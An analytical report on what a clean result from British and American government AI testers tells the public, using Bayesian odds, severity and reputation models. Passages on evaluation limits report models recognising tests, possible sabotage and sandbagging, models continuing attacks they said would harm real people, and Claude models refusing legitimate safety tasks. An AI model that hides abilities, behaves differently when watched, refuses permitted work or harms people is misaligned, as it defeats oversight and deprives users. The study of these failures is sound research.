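# What a government AI tester's clean result is worth, and why it depends on the tester being seen to fail models

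## What government AI testers do and what they publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States are government bodies that test advanced AI models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Neither body licenses models, and both depend heavily on private developers to share them voluntarily, often before public release. The testers publish some of their results, developers quote others, and the rest stay private.

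If such a test finds no serious problems with a model, its developer can tell the public so. How much weight the public should give that result depends on what the tester would have reported about a worse model. If the report would have been the same, it carries no information. Economists who study certification know this problem from audits and credit ratings, and their answer implies that AI developers may have selfish reasons to want a government tester that can criticise them.

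### Two testers without powers of compulsion

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the task of minimising surprise from rapid progress in AI, arguing that states should provide "publicly accountable evaluations". It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. A ministerial statement ten days later, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), gave national security and protection from crime as reasons for the work. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025).

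AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described itself as "not a regulator" but a secondary check, and said it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release models. At the end of 2025 access still depended on agreement. Beaumont mentions memoranda of understanding between the government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each with a commitment to work with AISI. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance and that statutory powers should replace it.

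The American body has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and by 2 April 2024 it had agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly, according to a list of posts by the AI Security Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, told its staff and partners that CAISI would stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report calls it CAISI because its published model evaluations use that name.

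NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign adversaries' models, including for hidden backdoors. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A tester with that job has a reason to want American models to look good, apart from any pressure from developers.

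The US government moved closer to mandatory testing in 2026 but did not impose it. On 2 June President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under a clause quoted in the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order is not to be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the framework by 4 August and that it was still voluntary.

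A bill that two members of Congress introduced on 10 November would change this. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give access before release, and that they could generally release only after carrying out the reviewers' recommendations. The National Security Agency, not CAISI, would do the reviews. Late that month, *United States*, a survey of the new requirements by the lawyer Tam, counted several bipartisan proposals for mandatory evaluation or audit, none of them yet law.

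CAISI is also small, and its position within government is unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the reporter that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. The halt in publishing was not total, since by mid-November NIST was listing guidance from the centre, under its new name, on how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. Such guidance is not a test result and doesn't help outsiders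 judge a particular model.

### Capabilities, safeguards and the time before release

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives the tester access to a model before its launch. The developer can then fix problems the tester finds before release and cite the testing at launch, but it can also refuse access. Once a model is on public sale, a government can test it much as any customer could, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical files that make it up), anyone can download and run it. Access before release is therefore the favour that matters most, and it is usually what people mean by cooperative access, which the developer grants voluntarily and can withdraw.

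Testers have little time at this stage. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot scheme that tests models in tiers. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another week or two on manual work, including some probing by experts. A large jump calls for full expert red-teaming and perhaps studies with human participants, which can take several weeks. The paper acknowledges that the quick tier has low accuracy and leaves open whether it might miss dangers that a slower one would catch. A model that raises no alarm in the first tier gets the least thorough examination, so a reader of a reassuring result would want to know which tiers the testers used.

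Government testers test both capabilities and safeguards. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can answer expert questions on microbiology or break into a target computer and find a "flag" that the testers have hidden there. In a human uplift study, testers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, and a safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past them. Testers may also have to get past the safeguards before they can measure a capability.

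A safeguard that gives way after a few minutes counts against a model, but a high capability score does not necessarily do so. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, is dangerous in the wrong hands, but a developer can also sell it to people who defend computer networks. A low capability score can mislead, because the testers may have failed to draw out what the model can do. The AI Security Institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come near the most that a well-motivated attacker might achieve.

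### Who gets to publish the result

An institute can publish a result in its own report, where the testers choose the wording. One example is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. But the AI Safety Institute promised to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

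The developer may instead publish the result in its system card, the document in which it describes a new model and how it was tested. There it may report that a government institute examined the model, and may summarise what the institute found. Because the developer controls the document, a reader who sees nothing else cannot tell what the developer left out, even if everything in the passage is accurate.

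Testers also report some results in private briefings to the developer or to other parts of government. These briefings can do a great deal of good, because a developer can fix a flaw that the public never hears about. By Beaumont's account, AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute also briefs national security partners on emerging capabilities. But a private finding does nothing for the tester's public reputation until somebody discloses it.

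These channels show how independent a tester is, if independence means being able to choose what to test and to publish the findings without the developer's consent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use a more demanding definition. Besides freedom of judgement and communication, they require the practical means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep doing so over time. On control of resources, they give an evaluator full credit only if no provider can withdraw those resources at its discretion. By that measure, a tester that relies on access that developers grant voluntarily is never fully independent, however frank its reports. They also draw on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry and feel pressure, even without censorship, to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. Such pressure is one way a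 tester can be captured, meaning that it drifts towards serving the firms it tests.

### What serves as a clean result

AISI does not certify models as safe. In its 2024 account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute wrote that its evaluations are not comprehensive safety assessments, that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'", and that it gives feedback without any warranty of accuracy. The AI Security Institute explained in *Early lessons* that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to work as certification.

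The tests still produce reassuring statements, and readers use them. In this report, a clean result is a published or quoted statement that a test of stated scope found nothing serious. It does not certify that the model is safe. A private assurance to the developer does not count until someone publishes or quotes it. The result applies only within the stated scope, so a statement about cyber-attacks gives no assurance about biological risks.

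Testers word their published results more cautiously than "clean" suggests. An AISI case study of April 2026 examined whether four models would sabotage safety research they were supposed to help with, and the website Nexairi summarises its main result as "no confirmed instances" under the tested conditions. The testers may therefore have suspected cases that they could not confirm. In an older account of its early work, the AI Safety Institute reported that chatbots and search engines in many instances give would-be wrongdoers "broadly the same level of information", though it found exceptions. It also wrote that current AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, "aren't yet demonstrating fully autonomous behaviours". That statement was part of a demonstration for the 2023 summit, which the institute expressly did not offer as robust evaluation. Neither of the older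 statements names a model, so no developer could have taken much credit from them.

An adverse finding is a published result that reflects badly on a model or its safeguards, whether or not it leads to any action. One example is the same institute's early report that users broke a model's safeguards at once with basic prompting. A single study can contain both clean and adverse results. According to Nexairi's summary of the sabotage study, two of Anthropic's Claude models frequently refused to help with legitimate safety tasks, which is a defect in a research assistant, though not sabotage.

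A failure verdict is a narrower kind of adverse finding, that a model did not meet a stated standard. The tester has to fix that standard in advance. When the AI Security Institute wrote *Early lessons*, it had only begun to identify capability thresholds, and it described defining beforehand which results would count as crossing one as a longer-term ambition. Without a threshold, a tester can report that a model's safeguards broke in ten minutes, but not that the model failed. For institutes in that position, "failing" a model mostly has to mean reporting adverse findings, and readers must judge for themselves how bad each one is.

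### The argument in four premises

1. A clean result persuades only if an unacceptable model would probably not have got one.
2. Outsiders learn whether this is so mainly from seeing the tester report failures.
3. Developers gain when their clean results persuade.
4. So developers gain from a tester that can fail them.

The first premise concerns the false-pass rate, the share of unacceptable models to which a tester would give a clean result. The rate is low for a strict tester and high for a lax one, which passes nearly every model. A clean result from a lax tester is therefore worth little, even when the model deserves it.

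Outsiders cannot observe that rate directly, which is why the argument needs its second premise. The rate is also hard to infer from the tests themselves, because the AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to game the results. That precaution is sensible, and it leaves the tester's record as the main evidence. "Failures" here includes adverse findings of all kinds.

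The third premise is that customers, governments and investors care about the result and treat a developer better for a clean one that they believe. Developers at least talk as though trust matters to them. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announces agreements with both institutes, presents the work as a way to "build public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". Such announcements are easy to make, and they do not show that a strict tester would benefit Microsoft more than a lenient one.

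The fourth line is a conclusion from the other three, which show only that strictness has a benefit for developers. A developer gains from a strict tester when its models pass and loses when they fail. Whether the benefit exceeds the risk depends on the developer and on how good it expects its models to be.

A further conclusion is that a government tester's independence partly sustains itself. The main risk of independence is that a developer who dislikes the tester's reports may stop sharing models. If developers also benefit from the tester's credibility, some of them will tolerate criticism to keep that benefit. Independence would fully sustain itself if the benefit were enough to keep developers cooperating. The weaker conclusion here is that the benefit offsets only part of the risk, and something else, such as public money or legal powers, has to address the rest.

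### Earlier versions in writing on AI

Parts of this argument have been in the literature on AI auditing for some years. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) hold that audits contribute to trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. They infer that auditors need strong incentives to report accurately, and protection when they raise concerns. The condition about trusted auditors is close to the first premise of the argument here. The condition about consequences is an addition to that argument, because a tester could in principle show that it is strict by publishing bad results that have no consequences.

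Their article condenses a longer 2020 report by 59 authors, which says more about the developers' side. The report points to financial accounting, where firms prefer to engage credible auditors, and suggests that auditors might publish their results to increase confidence in the audit process, an idea similar to the second premise. But it leaves open who would pay for auditing, and calls for research into how auditing could become self-sustaining. The accounting comparison is also inexact, because a company hires and pays its auditor, whereas a government institute is publicly funded and needs the developer's permission.

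The institutes have described themselves in similar terms. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) attributed the legitimacy of outside evaluators to their independence and lack of conflicts of interest, and listed public confidence among the benefits. Beaumont went further, writing that developers keep working with AISI "because our evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk". His claim is close to the fourth premise, but he had an interest in making it, and developers may value rigorous private advice without wanting rigorous public criticism.

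Whether testing needs to be compulsory depends partly on how strongly developers' own gain motivates them to cooperate. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind the November bill, argues that voluntary testing cannot substitute for national security oversight, according to MeriTalk, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted statutory powers in Britain for a similar reason. If developers gained enough to keep cooperating with a tester that criticises them, a government would less urgently need legal powers to secure access, though it might still want those powers to stop a release.

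## How much a clean result tells the public

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, treats persuasion as a matter of degree. The first premise makes it sound like a matter of yes or no, because it says a clean result persuades only if an unacceptable model would probably not have got one. Under Bayes' rule, even a tester that misses most unacceptable models can move opinion a little. Its clean results are worthless only if it passes acceptable and unacceptable models at the same rate.

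### Two testers and one set of numbers

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. If the public thinks a model 80% likely to be acceptable, the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. To get the odds after a clean result, multiply the old odds by the pass rate of acceptable models divided by the false-pass rate. In symbols, with A for an acceptable model, U for an unacceptable one and C for a clean result:

P(A | C) / P(U | C) = [P(A) / P(U)] × [P(C | A) / P(C | U)]

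The vertical bar means "given", so P(C | U) is the probability of a clean result given an unacceptable model, which is the false-pass rate. Statisticians call the last bracket the likelihood ratio, or in this simple case the Bayes factor. The test affects the formula only through the two rates in this ratio, so a tester's budget or expertise matters only through its effect on them.

Suppose that a strict tester passes 95% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones, while a lax tester passes 95% and 90%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real institute. An acceptable model is 4.75 times as likely to pass as an unacceptable one under the strict tester, and about 1.06 times as likely under the lax one. The table shows the results for 100 models, 80 of them acceptable, if each either passes or fails.

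| | Strict tester | Lax tester |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable models that pass (of 80) | 76 | 76 |
| Unacceptable models that pass (of 20) | 4 | 18 |
| Belief that a model is acceptable after a pass | 95% | 81% |
| Belief that a model is acceptable after a fail | 20% | 67% |

A pass from the strict tester raises the public's confidence that a model is acceptable from 80% to 95%, because 76 of the 80 models that pass are acceptable. A pass from the lax tester raises it only to about 81%. A fail from the lax tester is not very informative either, since it fails two acceptable models for every unacceptable one. These figures assume that the public knows both rates, but in practice it has to infer them, mainly from the tester's record.

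The formula shows that the first premise is slightly too strong. A tester that passed 60% of unacceptable models would not meet the premise's condition, but a pass from it would still raise belief to about 86%. The later steps of the argument need only the weaker claim that a clean result is more persuasive when the false-pass rate is lower, other things being equal. That qualification is needed because a tester can also be too harsh. If it failed acceptable models as often as unacceptable ones, the ratio would be 1 again.

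Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the odds needed for release from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Someone who thinks releasing an unacceptable model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one should want odds of at least 100 to 1 that the model is acceptable before release. A pass from the strict tester gives odds of only 19 to 1. To reach 100 to 1 from the same starting point, the tester would need a false-pass rate below 4%, so even a fairly strict tester may not be strict enough for the gravest risks.

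### Mayo's severity requirement

The premise as worded is closer to a rival account of evidence, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2026) gives in *Severe Testing*. In her account, data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. She calls that probability the severity of the test. The strict tester would catch 80% of unacceptable models, so when it passes a model, the claim that the model is acceptable has passed with a severity of 80%. With the lax tester, the severity is only 10%, and Mayo would say that the pass is hardly evidence at all.

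Severity measures how well someone has tested a claim, not how probable the claim is. If the public trusts a developer enough to think its model 99% likely to be acceptable, it will still think so after a pass from the lax tester. A Bayesian can agree, but the test has added almost nothing to that confidence. If the public thinks a model only 20% likely to be acceptable, a pass from the strict tester raises the figure to 54%. The claim has then survived a fairly severe test but is only slightly more likely than not to be true. Severity is useful where people disagree about how far to trust AI developers, because they can agree on how well a tester probed a model without agreeing on how likely the model was to be acceptable before the test.

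Mayo also argues against relying on Bayes factors alone, partly because a Bayes factor is computed from the data in hand and doesn't account for how those data were selected. If five strict testers examine an unacceptable model and their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one result will be clean, and the developer can quote that one. A reader who thinks the quoted result is the only one will believe the model is 95% likely to be acceptable, when the right figure is about 86%. A Bayesian can also reach the right figure by treating the evidence as "the developer had a clean result to quote" rather than "this test was clean". Either way, the false-pass rate has to cover everything between the test and the statement the public reads, including the developer's choice of which result to quote.

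Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, defend the Bayesian side while granting that severity matters. They define a severe test as one that can be expected in advance to yield a lot of evidence. They object that Mayo's requirement is unclear unless the alternative to the claim is specified. A single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does little to rule out "fewer than 80% are white". Mayo takes the same example as a warning that evidence can favour a claim over a weak alternative even when the claim has been badly tested.

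How much the public can learn from an AI model's clean result depends on what kind of bad model the test would have caught. A tester may be strict about some faults and lax about others. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to apply this reasoning to Google DeepMind's case that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers asked whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found that the same tests supported weaker claims better than stronger ones, and gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked the stealth of the most capable humans. The two people who weighed the evidence this way found it a valuable discipline but did not find the outputs directly useful.

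### Three ways for a fault to escape

An unacceptable model can get a clean result because the tester cannot detect the fault, because the developer does not let the tester look in the right place, or because the tester finds the fault and does not publish it. To catch the model in public, the tester has to have access, detect the fault and disclose it. If an uncaught model always gets a clean result, the false-pass rate is

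1 − (chance of access × chance of detection given access × chance of disclosure given detection).

The strict tester's false-pass rate of 20% could come from full access, full disclosure and an 80% chance of detecting a fault. If the same tester published only one in eight of the faults it found, its false-pass rate would be 90%, the same as the lax tester's, with no change in its staff or methods. The public may therefore be unable to tell a tester that misses faults from one that finds them but doesn't publish them.

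**The tester cannot detect the fault.** Some faults are rare. Kaur considers a test that a model passes if it gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used public set. The table shows an unacceptable model's chance of passing, depending on how often it answers harmfully. The last column starts with a belief of 80% and updates it using Kaur's comparison with a model that answers harmfully half as often.

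| Harmful answers from the unacceptable model | Chance of none in 520 prompts | Belief after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 80.4% |

The same test is very strict about a common fault but almost worthless for detecting a rare one. In the first row, even the better model would pass only about 7% of the time. These calculations treat prompts as independent trials, but real test sets contain many variations on the same few requests, which makes a lucky pass more likely.

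A skilled attacker who adapts to a model's replies may separate good models from bad ones far more efficiently than a larger set of fixed prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attacking campaign that succeeds against 90% of unacceptable models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence, when it fails, as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand fault. But such campaigns take time, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. Often they have only "black-box" access, which lets them send prompts and read replies but not inspect the model itself. Developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation, or substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. A tester who unknowingly examined the weaker version could understate what the released model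 can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) argues that deeper access would reduce such errors, with some loss of security.

A model may also behave differently under test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, checked for this. In 13% to 17% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned without prompting that it might be in a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 27% to 36%. On ordinary programming tasks, models could barely tell the institute's simulations from real use. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise because they put the model in unusually sensitive situations. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might have missed a model inclined to sabotage, since it might act only when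 confident of getting away with it. Their result is decent evidence against careless sabotage in the scenarios they tried, but much weaker evidence against sabotage by a model that takes care to avoid detection.

Newer models have made this problem worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put several models through simulations of a July 2026 incident in which a model under evaluation tried to attack real people. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some of the results because it was too aware of being in a simulation. They also suspected that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors partly because it realised that it might be under evaluation. Most of the models often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said that it would harm real people. A tester who only asked questions could therefore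 have given a clean result to a model that failed when given a task.

Testers can plant faults to measure how many they miss. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared some models that concealed their abilities ("sandbagging") and some that did not, and a second team tried to tell them apart. Because the organisers know which models are which, they can count the misses. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for comparison, but that almost none report how often their tests detect it. Publishing that rate would give outsiders a direct estimate of one part of the false-pass rate, though the estimate would be too low if real models hide their abilities better than the planted ones do.

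**The developer restricts the tester's access.** This overlaps with weak testing, since a tester with little information also has worse methods, but some gaps are plainly limits on access. The British institute's researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. That makes the clean result for GPT-5 harder to interpret, because testers would expect signs that a model had recognised the test to appear in its reasoning.

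Some testers get good access, and access may be improving. In their investigation later in 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues had the full reasoning of every model they analysed, including OpenAI's, and ran the models with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. Evaluators outside government may get less access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, finds no agreed meaning of "sufficient access" and cites earlier research in which some companies allowed outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Companies have legitimate reasons for caution, such as the risk that trade secrets or the model itself will be stolen. But a clean result is equally uninformative about what the tester could not see, whether the developer was hiding a fault or protecting a secret.

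**A tester may find a fault and not disclose it.** As one would expect, there is little evidence on whether this happens. The Star reports that the British institute keeps a lot of its research private, but that is not evidence of false reassurance, since the institute may have good reason not to publish instructions for an attack. The public could be misled if a tester publishes a reassuring statement on one subject while withholding a serious fault in another, or if the developer quotes only the reassuring part of a mixed report.

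### What independence can cure

Independence directly addresses false passes that happen because a tester stays silent about problems it found. It also solves part of the access problem, because an independent tester can choose where to look within the access it has, but it does not oblige the developer to hand over training records or the model's reasoning.

Independence does not make a tester better at detecting faults. A tester might have full access and publish everything it finds, yet detect only half of the unacceptable models. If it passes 95% of acceptable ones, a clean result raises belief that a model is acceptable from 80% to 88%. That is well above the lax tester's 81% but well short of the strict tester's 95%, and closing the remaining gap takes time, skill and scientific progress. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about legal powers,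 that mandatory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a system can conceal its capabilities from evaluators. A government that secured its tester's independence but left it short of staff would get frank but incomplete reports.

### What a weak test is still good for

A clean result from a weak tester can still rule out gross faults. Of the 20 unacceptable models in the example, the lax tester catches two. Suppose that those two have gross faults, such as giving weapons instructions to anyone who asks, and that the other 18 have subtler ones. A clean result then reduces the chance of a gross fault from 2% to zero, although it raises the overall chance that the model is acceptable by only about one percentage point. For common faults, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a bad one. Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of one in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times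 as much evidence as a single harmful answer.

This is a good reason to run cheap tests, but it does not refute the premise. The lax tester in this example is strict about gross faults, so its clean result is informative about them. The objection succeeds only if readers take the result to cover gross faults alone. If a developer cites it as a sign that the model is acceptable overall, the test hardly supports that claim.

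A better reason to value a weak tester is that its private advice can lead to repairs. Xander Davies, a team leader at the British institute, told the New York Times that companies do try to fix the problems it reports to them. Suppose developers repair half of the unacceptable models before release because of such advice. Then 90 models in 100 are acceptable instead of 80, a large gain in safety that comes from the repairs. A reader who knows about the repairs should already be 90% confident that a model is acceptable before seeing its result, and a pass from the lax tester would add less than one percentage point.

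A reader who doesn't know about the repairs might still take the clean result as a sign that the model has been through the process, and reasonably trust the model more. But an announcement that the institute had tested the model and the developer had acted on its advice would justify the same trust. How much testing improves models also depends on why the tester is weak. A tester that can't detect faults will prompt few repairs. One that finds most faults but reports them only to the developer may improve safety as much as a strict tester would, even though the public learns almost nothing from its clean results.

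## What a published failure shows about the tester

The second premise is that outsiders judge a tester's strictness mainly by whether it ever reports a failure. Bayes' rule applies to the tester's record as well as to its test results on models, because the record is evidence about the tester.

### Ten passes and then a failure

Suppose the public thinks a new tester is equally likely to be strict or lax. The strict tester works as before, passing 95% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. If four models in five are acceptable, it passes 80% of the models it tests. For simplicity, the lax tester now passes everything. The example also assumes that both testers publish every result, that models come at random from the same pool, and that neither tester changes over time.

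| Record so far | Chance that the tester is strict | Belief in the next model if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 50% | 87% |
| Five passes | 25% | 83% |
| Ten passes | 10% | 81% |
| Ten passes and one failure | 100% | 95% |

The tester's first pass is useful evidence because there is a fair chance that the tester is strict. But each pass makes that slightly less likely, because lax testers pass more models. A strict tester would pass ten models in a row only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10), while a lax one would always do so. After ten straight passes, the chance that the tester is strict has fallen from 50% to about 10%, and an eleventh pass raises confidence in a model only from 80% to about 81%. The eleventh developer benefits much less from its pass than the first did, though its model may be just as good.

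The lax tester in this example never fails a model, so a single failure proves that the tester is strict, however many passes came before it. After the next pass, belief that the model is safe rises to 95%.

A single failure doesn't prove that a real tester is strict, because even a lax one will fail a model now and then. The lax tester in the earlier table passes 95% of acceptable models and 90% of unacceptable ones, so it fails six models in 100, while the strict tester fails 20. After ten passes and one failure, the chance that the tester is strict is only 40%. After ten passes and three failures, it is 88%.

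A failure counts for more if outsiders can confirm that the model deserved it. The lax tester fails six models, but four of those are acceptable models failed by mistake. The strict tester also fails four acceptable models, but it catches 16 unacceptable ones, while the lax tester catches two. After ten passes, one confirmed failure therefore raises the chance that the tester is strict to 61%, compared with 40% for an unconfirmed failure. A failure that turns out to be a mistake doesn't raise it at all. This gives testers a good reason to publish their evidence along with their verdicts.

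### Why a strict tester may have a spotless record

The models may all have been acceptable. Suppose years of heavy use reveal no serious fault in any of the ten models that passed. A strict tester would have passed ten such models 60% of the time, so the chance that the tester is strict falls only to 37%, not to 10%. A reader who expects nearly every model to be acceptable should likewise not count a run of passes heavily against the tester, though that reader had little need for the test.

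The other innocent explanation is private repair. If the developer fixes a fault before launch, the published result may cover only the repaired model. If this happens with every fault that a strict tester finds, its public record looks the same as a lax tester's, and the public's estimate of the chance that the tester is strict stays at 50%. On the figures used so far, repairing all those faults would make 96 models in 100 acceptable, compared with 80 under a lax tester. A public that cannot tell which kind of tester it has should expect only 88 in 100 to be acceptable, so developers get credit for only half the improvement. The dozens of vulnerabilities that Beaumont mentioned suggest that something like this may be happening in Britain.

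A tester that has never failed a model may still be strict, but it has no way to prove it. The argument for visible failure depends only on that lack of proof.

The evidence from a published failure can also go out of date. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) studies firms whose quality changes over time depending on their past investment. When customers learn about quality through good news, a firm's incentive to invest falls as its reputation rises. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, describes the cycle that follows when good news is conclusive: the firm's reputation jumps to the top, the firm slackens, and its reputation drifts down until the firm has reason to work again. For a tester, a published failure is good news of this kind. Suppose that before each new test there is a 10% chance that a strict tester turns lax for good, perhaps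 because its best staff leave or a new government changes its task. Four passes after a failure that proved it strict, the chance that it is still strict has fallen to about half.

### Failing only the firms that the government distrusts

The example has so far treated all failures alike, but a government tester might be lenient with its own country's developers and harsh on a rival country's. Economists and political scientists have studied how much anyone can learn from an adviser with such biases.

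Political scientists usually trace the idea to Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), which shows that a rational decision-maker should sometimes prefer a biased source. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser warns the decision-maker of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's could not, because a project that even its supporters advise against is probably very bad.

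Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, put this into a formula. An adviser knows the merit of a project, a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −t and t, and can say only "good" or "bad". The adviser's own bias is a, and he says "good" if the merit plus his bias is above zero. The decision-maker knows the bias, and so can work out the average merit behind each answer:

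- after "good", (t − a) / 2
- after "bad", (−t − a) / 2

Let t be 10. A neutral adviser's "bad" then means an average merit of −5. An adviser with a bias of 6 in favour of the project says "bad" only if the merit is below −6, which means an average of −8. A sceptic with a bias of −6 says "bad" whenever the merit is below 6, which means an average of only −2. A decision-maker who leans towards the project by three points would go ahead despite the sceptic's "bad". But the sceptic's praise means an average merit of 8, compared with 5 for the neutral adviser's.

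An American tester's criticism of an American model would be more persuasive than its criticism of a Chinese one, because readers expect a tester to favor its own country's developers. The American center has published evaluations of Chinese models and also has the task of protecting American technology from foreign regulation, so its criticism of an American developer would be unusually persuasive.

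Suppose the public thinks a tester is equally likely to be strict or partisan. A partisan tester passes every domestic model, but both kinds fail 20% of foreign models. A foreign failure then leaves the chance that the tester is strict at 50%. If a partisan tester instead fails half of all foreign models, the first foreign failure lowers that chance from 50% to 29%, and each further one lowers it more. A clean result for a foreign model would raise it from 50% to 62%. In both cases, a single domestic failure proves that the tester is strict, because a partisan one never fails a domestic model.

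The tester's reports of failures in foreign models may still be careful and correct, and they can show that the tester knows how to find a fault. But they don't show whether it would publish the same fault in a domestic model, so in the false-pass formula they are evidence about detection but not about disclosure.

Readers who distrust the tester may even think better of a model it attacks. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, start from studies in which negative information about a candidate strengthened voters' good opinion of him, and look for scenarios in which a rational voter would react that way. Similarly, a foreign customer who believed that the tester attacked only its own country's most serious competitors would take an attack as a sign of quality.

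### The honest mechanic

A tester that knows how much failing a model would help its reputation has a reason to fail one. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic to show how much damage such a motive can do.

A series of motorists each decide whether to hire the mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A motorist gains 1 from the right repair, loses 2 from the wrong one and gets nothing by staying away. These numbers are illustrative, but the loss has to be larger than the gain. An honest mechanic wants what his customers want, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Motorists can see which repairs the mechanic did for earlier customers, but not whether the cars needed them.

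Suppose that there is only a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest.

1. An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines he sees and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each new engine doubles the odds that he is dishonest. After eight in a row, the chance is 72%, and nobody will hire him again.
2. Suppose that he has replaced seven in a row, and the eighth car really does need a new engine. An honest mechanic who replaces it will lose his business. If he does a needless tune-up instead, he proves that he is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one. If he cares enough about future customers, he does the tune-up.
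3. The eighth motorist can work this out. An honest mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs and a dishonest one will replace the engine whatever it needs, so either way the repair is wrong half the time. The motorist expects to lose 0.5 on average and stays away.
4. Seven engines in a row are now enough to end the business, which puts the honest mechanic in the same position with the seventh car. The seventh motorist stays away too, then the sixth, and so on back to the first.

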